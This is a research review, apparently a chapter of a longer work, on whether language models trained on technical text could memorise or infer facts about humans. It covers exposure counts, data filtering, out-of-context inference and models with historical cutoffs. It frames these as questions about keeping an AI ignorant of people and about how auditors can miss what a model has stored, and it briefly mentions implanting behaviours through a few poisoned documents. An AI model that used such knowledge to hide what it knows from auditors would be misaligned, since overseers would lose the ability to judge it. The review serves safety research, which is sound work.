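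In their second theorem, Wan and Mei state that the model's probability for the next token approximates Solomonoff's, because M̄ approximates M. But M̄ being smaller than M doesn't make the two close, and dividing one lower bound by another doesn't give a bound on the ratio of the quantities they bound. Under their formula, M̄ also becomes about four times smaller relative to the model's probabilities with every additional token. They note that this factor cancels when the predictions are rescaled to add up to one. The rescaling recovers the model's own predictions, but it doesn't show that they are close to Solomonoff's.

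The paper supports the theory with an experiment on choosing examples for a prompt. Examples improved a model's performance more when the model was less confident of the right answer. This finding is useful, but many theories of learning would predict it, since a learner gains little from what it already knows.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest more modestly that in-context learning in large language models may be a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". They also point out that their own networks trained on random programs, whereas language models train on text that people wrote. This difference matters because, under Li and Teng's assumptions, a model approaches the ideal predictor for the mixture of environments in its training data as its average loss approaches the minimum. It would become a Solomonoff inducer only if that mixture gave every computable process its Solomonoff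 weight.

A language model trained on a technical library would therefore approach an ideal reader of such libraries. Its average loss could be low even if it had not learned rare facts about the authors, so developers would have to test it on those facts directly.

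## Rare facts in training text: how many exposures a model needs at each size

The simplest way to find out whether a model has learned a rare fact is to ask it. Researchers who do this usually count exposures, the number of times the fact appeared in the model's training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) defines sample efficiency as recall of facts plotted against exposures. This measure suits an AI kept ignorant of people better than average loss does, because many of the revealing clues about people in a technical library are rare.

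### Smooth averages and sudden learning

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, using models with between 290 million and 6 billion parameters. The longest run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, while the largest models trained on only 10 billion tokens.

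The average loss fell smoothly, as usual. The loss on a single token typically stayed high for a long time, dropped sharply and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

loss(t) = after + (before − after) / (1 + e^(λ(t − t₀)))

Here t is the number of training steps, "before" and "after" are the two loss levels, t₀ is the middle of the drop and λ sets how steep it is. In an invented example where a token's loss falls from 6 nats to 0.5, with t₀ at step 50,000 and λ equal to 0.001, most of the drop happens within about 4,400 steps. At step 40,000 the loss is still 5.9998, so the curve up to that point shows almost no sign of the drop.

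The drops in loss have a similar shape for all tokens but come at very different times. Many come early and progressively fewer come later, roughly following a power law, and adding them up reproduces the smooth average loss curve. The same pattern appears when loss is plotted against the amount of data or the size of the model. The drops tend to come late for rare tokens and for tokens that a model can predict only from a lot of earlier text.

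To check the explanation, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems, with the same number of problems at each of ten difficulty levels. The model learned the easy levels first, and its average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. So the shape of the average loss curve seems to come mostly from the mix of easy and hard items in the data.

A model that shows no sign of knowing something may therefore be close to learning it. An earlier run can help predict when that will happen, since the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random starting points. But these curves don't show how many exposures a fact needs, because a model may learn to predict a rare word from grammar or spelling without learning the fact.

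### Larger models memorise faster

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorised if the model's top guess for it was right. Larger models needed fewer passes over the text to memorise 90% of it. They also memorised more before their loss on unseen text began to rise, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference.

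A second experiment measured how much a model retains from text it is trained on only once. The researchers trained a model on one new batch of text, then resumed its ordinary training. The share of the batch's tokens that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It levelled off at a higher share in larger models, which suggests that they forget less. But a model can correctly predict many tokens in text it was never trained on, and larger models predict more of them, so some of the difference may not be due to memory.

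In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) separated memory from good guessing by giving GPT-Neo models the openings of passages from their training data. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Across models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points.

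For comparison, they gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, and a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly any better than small ones, so most of GPT-Neo's improvement with size must have come from memory. (The 40% is not the share of the whole training set that the model had memorised, because the sample deliberately contained many passages that occur hundreds of times.)

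The models rarely reproduced passages that had only a few copies in the training data. They also reproduced more when given longer prompts. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. An auditor who uses short prompts could easily miss something a model has stored.

Larger models don't need fewer exposures for every kind of learning. Researchers found in 2025 that implanting a behaviour in a model takes a nearly constant number of documents across model sizes.

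### Counting exposures exactly

Nobody knows exactly how often a real fact appears in web text or in how many wordings, so researchers use facts about invented people. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, wrote biographies of 20,000 such people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and three other facts. They mixed the biographies into web text for a total of a billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times.

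A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. An ideal inducer that trusted the text would need one exposure, so it would be between 10 and 100 times as data-efficient as the small model for facts like these. This range is a rough measurement of τ, the number of times a learner must see an item to learn it in Michaud's theory. However, it comes from a tiny model, and the same model needed fewer exposures when it trained on biographies alone.

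Lu and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether lower-precision arithmetic harms learning. They trained the same model with 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. With biographies alone, the 4-bit version needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, but its loss was only 0.5% higher, so a developer watching the ordinary loss curve would hardly have noticed the difference. Its loss on the facts was 0.32 nats higher when every fact counted equally and 0.04 nats higher when each fact counted in proportion to its frequency. Half the weight in the second average fell on people who appeared 256 times, whose facts both versions recalled well.

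Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used similar biographies to measure how much models with 1 million to 500 million parameters can store. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their shape. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

These figures imply that a larger model can store the same facts after fewer exposures. Suppose a library contains a billion bits of separate facts. A model with 500 million parameters could store nearly all of them after 1,000 exposures, and a model with a billion parameters could do it after 100. Doubling the size cuts the exposures needed by 90% here because the smaller model is almost full, so this result is little guide to what happens in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

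A fact is also harder to learn when it is surrounded by text of no use for storing it. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk in the training text | Approximate bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1 |
| 100 | seven eighths | 0.05 |
| 300 | seven eighths | 0.33 |
| 600 | seven eighths | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | seven eighths | 0.77 |

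For a model learning about people, nearly all of a technical library is junk in this sense, much more than seven eighths. The model should therefore learn facts about people a good deal more slowly, although engineering text has regularities that make it easier to store than junk without them.

Labels can undo much of this protection. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful passage, like the name of a site at the start of a web page, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to twofold, even though they didn't tell the model what the marker meant. Labeling each document in a library with its source might similarly help a model learn from the few sources that contain the most information about people.

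### Facts that few documents mention

Experiments with invented people use small models. For large models, researchers have to estimate how often real facts appear in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), using trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For that question, they counted a training document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

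In a hand check of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may state the answer three or four times. This suggests that BLOOM needed fewer exposures than Lu and Zhang's small model, though trivia answers are easier to guess than the birthdays of invented people.

Common facts might be easier, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full dataset and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but barely changed it on questions that had few, because the model had done badly on those even with the full dataset.

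They then plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its size, and the points lay close to a straight line. If the trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match the accuracy of people who can read the source text. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10¹⁵, as an example of the scale needed. Even that is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model plotted, which has fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters.

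A newer estimate is much lower. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Their formula for a score between 0 and 1, fitted to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores. A model ten times larger scores as well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works.

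That result may overstate the effect of size, because S isn't a count of exposures. A new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts and repeats only some of the old ones. The models could also choose which references to give, so they could stick to the best-known papers. The citation counts of the papers they recalled are better evidence. The median was 2,419 citations for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For the version with 405 billion, which is about 50 times larger, it was 806, or a third as many.

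DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though the rounded constants in their formula give about 33 trillion. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of rarity, because DeepSeek's scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with the number of works.

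Kandpal's lower figure is 20 times fifty trillion, and the higher one is 20,000 times fifty trillion. The tests differ, and recalling any ten papers on a topic is easier than answering a particular question. Still, the estimates are so far apart that a designer can't use any of them to predict the size at which a model would start to recall rare facts reliably. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, agree that failures on rare knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

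### Probing frontier models

If recall of obscure facts depends mainly on a model's size, we should be able to use recall to estimate the size of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. Bojie Li tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest are about little-known researchers and places. Li fitted a line relating score to size for 89 open models and used it to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters.

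Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis and found serious errors. Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed wrongly instead of declining to answer. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust that number much either.

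One of Li's findings did hold up in their checks. Among open models of the same size, recall of rare facts did not improve between 2023 and April 2026, although scores on tests of general skill often rose sharply. Better training over that period seems not to have helped models of a given size remember rare facts.

This is some evidence that models don't steadily approach the ideal inducer, which would remember every fact it read. But the models may have run out of storage capacity, in which case learning more from each exposure wouldn't let them store more facts. Li's paper cites estimates of capacity between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

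### Storing a fact and inferring one

Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model can store a fact that its training text states, and their design often rules out testing whether it can infer one. Lu and Zhang drew each person's facts independently at random, so even an ideal inducer couldn't work out someone's employer from their birthplace. Li chose facts that don't follow from other facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question for which they counted no relevant documents, because a count of zero was probably an error. Only those questions could have tested whether a model can give an answer it never saw in training.

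*Octen-WebGR* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two abilities. It trained models to produce the right web address from memory when given a search query. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that trained on each pair of query and address 16 times ranked the right address first for 67.4% of the pairs. A model with 14 billion parameters that trained on each pair only twice did so for 64.3%. Eight times as many exposures therefore made up for a 23-fold difference in size.

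The result was different for 4,000 new queries about pages that the models had already learned to find. Repeating the old queries more often didn't help the small model with these. Larger models were better at applying what they had stored to the new queries, and the one with 14 billion parameters got 22.1% right. But the training data contained the right addresses, and finding one from a new query is a much smaller step than inferring a fact that no document contains.

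Extra room could also delay inference. Li quotes a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues, which found that models memorise until they are full and only then switch to general methods (grokking). A larger model takes longer to fill. If the same holds for facts about people, a very large model with a small library could store every table of measurements without needing to infer what they have in common. The Octen result suggests the opposite, and neither experiment involved anything like a hidden account of human beings.

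### A trace that appears once

Suppose one document in a technical library sets the maximum volume of a factory alarm at 115 decibels, and nothing else in the library indicates how much noise people can tolerate. After training on the library in a single pass, a small model would almost certainly fail to recall the number. A very large model might recall it, but even large models are unreliable on facts that appear only a few times in their training text.

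Designers can't rely on this if the developer reuses the text. In the experiments on fixed amounts of text, each model in the eight-member ensemble passed over its data 32 times, so one appearance of the alarm limit would become 32 exposures. But Allen-Zhu and Li report that when each invented person had a single biography, repeated in fixed wording, a model could memorise it word for word and still answer almost no questions about the person. Varying the wording fixes this, and in their tests, having another model rewrite each biography 40 times barely reduced the number of facts a model could store. A developer who rewrites a small library to get more out of it would therefore also make its rare traces much easier for the model to use.

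Rarity also doesn't protect a document that the system can look up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing each answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. An AI with a search tool for its own library doesn't need to remember the alarm limit, as long as it has a reason to open the document.

Recalling "115 decibels" shows only that the model has stored the number. To reason with it, the model would also have to connect the number with the idea that somebody is listening and that too much noise would hurt them.

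### A trace that appears everywhere but is never stated

Base ten, by contrast, appears throughout a purely technical library, and a model learns it very early. But the fact that the library's writers have ten fingers is never stated there, so the model would have to infer it.

The estimates of 10¹⁸ or 50 trillion parameters concern facts that a few documents state outright, so they shouldn't reassure a designer who worries about what a model could infer from base ten, units of light or the three colour values in every picture. A small model can learn all of those patterns. Whether it also infers anything about the people who produced them depends on its ability to work out what no document says. Researchers can test that ability by removing a subject from the training data and checking whether larger models can reconstruct it.

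## Training with a subject removed: whether larger models reconstruct it

Developers sometimes remove a whole subject from a model's training text to stop people from using the model for harm. Experiments with these models are the closest existing test of whether an AI could work out what people are like from text that leaves people out.

### Taking out medicine, or part of biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that know biology but not medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and gave larger models proportionally more text. A classifier, a small network that sorts text into categories, found the medical passages.

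Rathi and Radford's simplest filter dropped every page that the classifier judged to be medical, which was 18% of them. This discarded a lot of non-medical text, because only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. It also left many medical tokens in the training data, because about 77% of all pages contain at least one. So they also filtered token by token, in two ways. Masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a blank marker.

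At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams and answered everyday health questions badly. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, because it had learned the ordinary meaning of "cold" but little about the illness. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

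The filter left far more clues about medicine than a technical library would leave about people. It was designed to keep text on psychology, pregnancy, childcare and public health. The models still couldn't reconstruct medicine, which is mildly reassuring, though they are tiny by current standards.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a more sensitive part of biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a gentler version, they used a classifier to recheck the documents from the final stage and removed only 4.96%, so nearly half of what the word list caught there was probably harmless.

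The filtered models scored at chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. Multiple-choice tests were a poor way to check for ignorance. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

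Training the filtered models further on Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores on the missing subject. But they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed the facts but not their ability to use them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Knowledge of people seems to include both, since the details of how a con artist gains trust are much more specialised than the fact that people make mistakes.

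### Larger models lose more and still learn more

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model. To measure the effect of size, Rathi and Radford calculated how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, the figure was about 30 times less with document filtering and about 7,000 times less with token removal. Both ratios grew with model size.

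These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. In this series, computing power grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with some 20 million parameters. With document filtering, it did about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million. (The main series starts at 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a curve beyond the measurements.)

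Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. That is true relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, because the unfiltered models improve faster. But the filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew. Making a model larger therefore still makes it harder to keep an AI ignorant of a subject, since designers with that goal care about what it knows rather than how much more it would have known with the full data.

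In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data. One test scored how well the models' rankings of altered proteins agreed with laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest model and the largest.

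| Proteins in the test | Rise without filtering | Rise with viral proteins removed | Share of the rise that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

Larger models thus got better at judging a class of proteins they had never seen, presumably because general rules about proteins carried over. They gained about a third of what the full data would have given them, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew, to 0.124, so reporting either trend alone would be misleading.

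The gap may not widen for every subject. In the largest protein model, one family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the damage on another test. Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training on the missing proteins restores the lost ability. For language models, they cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues, which reports that the same gap grows as models increase from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

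All these models are far below the frontier. Rathi and Radford gave the medical exams only to their largest models, because the smaller ones did too badly even when trained on unfiltered text. Their evidence on the effect of model size therefore comes entirely from loss on medical text, which can fall without the model learning much medicine.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. GPT-2 did something similar on a small scale, picking up some basic French from occasional phrases in the English pages it trained on. Filters will always miss something. Their best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective.

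Research on filtering for quality makes the warning more plausible. Developers usually train on only the best web pages and discard the rest as noise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best when computing power was limited, but that looser filters did better as it increased. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough training, models benefit even from documents with shuffled words, which preserve only how often each word occurs.

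Both papers show that a model with more computing power can learn from signals that a weaker one fails to use. Most traces of people in a technical library are signals of this kind. But neither paper removed a subject from the training data, so neither shows a model reconstructing one.

### Recognising a gap

A model's internal activity can mark a subject as unfamiliar even if the model has learned nothing about it. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each model to tell medical tokens from others. It did almost as well with the filtered models as with the unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But token filtering made it much harder to separate neurology from infectious disease with small models.

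Their explanation is that a model can easily tell text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't. An AI trained on a technical library might similarly detect that a user's apology is unlike anything in the library long before it could understand the apology. Token removal gives the model an extra clue, because it leaves blank markers where text was cut.

### What a low score can mean

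A filtered model may fail an exam because the answers can't be inferred from the remaining text, or because the model failed to infer them. Much of medicine consists of facts like the name a company gave a drug, which even an ideal reasoner couldn't recover once every trace of them was removed. Near-chance scores are therefore much stronger evidence that filtering can keep such facts from a model than that models are bad at inference.

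General facts about people are less arbitrary, and a model can infer them from traces such as cabin-pressure limits. To test whether it does, researchers need data that are known to imply the answer but never state it.

### Paris from 500 distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that could already answer ordinary geography questions, on statements about five places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". Each statement gave a rough distance or compass direction between a coded place and another city, nearly always a real one.

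"City 50337" was the code name for Paris. A place about 17,000 kilometres from Sydney lies on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from Santiago gives a second circle, which meets the first at no more than two points, and a third distance is enough to tell which point is correct. Treutlein and colleagues used 500 real cities for each coded place, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement revealed the answer. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and wrote every fact in five wordings, which made 25,225 statements.

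After this training, they asked the model what City 50337 was, without including any of the statements in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning. On average across the five places, it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there, with the four wrong ones taken from nearby countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

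An ideal reasoner would have done much better. Random errors of up to 200 kilometres largely cancel out over 500 distances, leaving enough information to place the city within about 10 kilometres. GPT-3.5's estimates of distances to other faraway cities were typically off by about 280 kilometres.

The model strongly favoured famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even after Treutlein and colleagues added distances to nearby cities in Turkey. Istanbul is about 350 kilometres from Ankara, so the distances ruled it out. The model also had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities for the main experiment to get around this bias, so the 56% figure overstates how well the model identifies cities in general.

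The experiment differs from the feared case because GPT-3.5 already knew Paris in detail, including its location and food, and only had to discover that a new label referred to it. An AI trained on a technical library would have no prior account of people to connect the clues to, so it would have to construct one. A closer analogy would be a model that had never read about France and had to infer from distances alone that people live there and eat boeuf bourguignon.

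### Hidden coins and unnamed rules

Other tasks in the same paper depended less on prior knowledge. In one, each document reported a single flip of a coin. The coin landed heads 70% of the time for half the models and 80% for the other half. Telling these rates apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model had to combine evidence from many documents.

When Treutlein and colleagues asked which figure was right, every model favoured 80%, but models trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. That difference let them identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. An auditor who asked only one model would have missed what it had learned.

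In the hardest task, each document showed three pairs of numbers that followed one of two rules, such as subtracting 1 or multiplying by 3. The documents never named the rules or mentioned that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly. When it had to pick the two rules from a list, it did better than the baseline but still badly.

Of the tasks, this one is the most similar to inferring people from a library, because nothing in the documents indicates that there is a hidden cause to find. The result suggests that a model can learn the effects of a hidden cause well before it can identify the cause. A model trained on technical documents might predict the layout of a control panel perfectly without having anything like the concept of a hand.

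GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both models. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at predicting held-out examples of the training data, so the difference would not have shown up in the loss. This is only suggestive evidence about size, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two models differ. Both models are also several generations old.

The same information was much less useful in a prompt than in training. Given up to 200 of the training documents, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins, perhaps partly because it wasn't allowed to reason in writing. So a model's failure to infer something from clues in a prompt doesn't establish that training it on those clues would be safe.

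Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models could make such inferences where safety was at stake, since realistic cases would be much more complex and the clues would be buried in irrelevant text. Later work has extended the range of inferences somewhat. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts stated in earlier training text to explain examples they are given later. It also discusses earlier findings that a model trained to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour, even though no training document described it.

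This kind of abduction means finding the best explanation for something among the facts one already knows. It would help an AI that had kept a few stray facts about people. For example, if one surviving footnote in a technical library mentioned that operators get tired, the model could use that fact to explain why manuals call for two signatures late in a shift. Without the footnote, the model would first have to come up with the idea that operators get tired.

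### Models that stop before 1931

A model trained only on old text has to deal with things that are new to it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions.

To test how well it predicts the future, they measured its average surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise is hard to interpret as a failure of reasoning, because nobody in 1930 could have deduced who would win an election in 1960. Surprise would also rise for an ideal inducer given the same books.

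Programming is a better test, because its rules can be learned from examples. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The researchers compared these models with others of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code.

The models trained on old text did far worse, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The 13-billion-parameter model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

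The model made a real inference about an unfamiliar kind of text from only a handful of examples. The inference was very modest, though, because arithmetic and the idea of a secret code were both in the old books, and the model had to connect them to an unfamiliar notation. Poor scans probably also held it back. In controlled tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books got only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave for the same computing power.

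Some text from after 1930 leaked into the training data. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library records are likely sources. The larger model may have learned more from the same leaks, or its data may have contained more of them.

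Publication date is one of the easiest things to filter by, because publishers usually print it in the book, and Levine and colleagues added a classifier to catch anachronisms. If information about a world war can get past those checks, a filter for signs of human beings has little chance of catching everything, because no cutoff date would exclude people from the data.

GPT-1900 has an even earlier training cutoff. It has 3.29 billion parameters and trained on 22 billion tokens, mostly from before 1900. Further training rewarded one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, for reasoning about experiments that the physics of its time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. That version scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test, and a later one did better.

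This is weaker evidence of discovery than it sounds, because people who already knew which experiments would overturn the old physics chose them as problems for the model. The rewards presumably also reflected modern answers, so hundreds of rounds of training could have guided the model towards them. A scientist in 1900 had to decide which of many odd results mattered, and an AI in a technical library would have to do the same with its clues.

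According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data also include some text from after 1900, which is why the developer built a cleaner one. A related model, *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data include Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons but nothing on special relativity. If several sizes of such a model trained on the same books, researchers could see whether the larger ones come closer to special relativity without being led to it.

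### Data without any human language

Old books and web text with medicine removed still contain a great deal about people, so models trained on them already have a detailed picture of human life when they infer anything about the missing subject. The protein models come closer to the feared case in this respect, because amino acid sequences contain no words. A model trained only on computer code would fall somewhere in between, since programmers write comments and name things in ordinary language.

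Even a protein database reflects human concerns, because biologists are more likely to sequence organisms that make people ill, feed them or grow well in a laboratory. Maiwald and colleagues tested their models' knowledge of proteins, which doesn't show whether any of the models had learned about this bias.

A protein model can't answer questions in words, so researchers would need an indirect test. They could use Rathi and Radford's method to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, then check whether it can separate well-studied organisms from neglected ones and whether this is easier with larger models. Success would show that the model had picked up a bias in how the data was collected, but not that it had any concept of someone collecting it.
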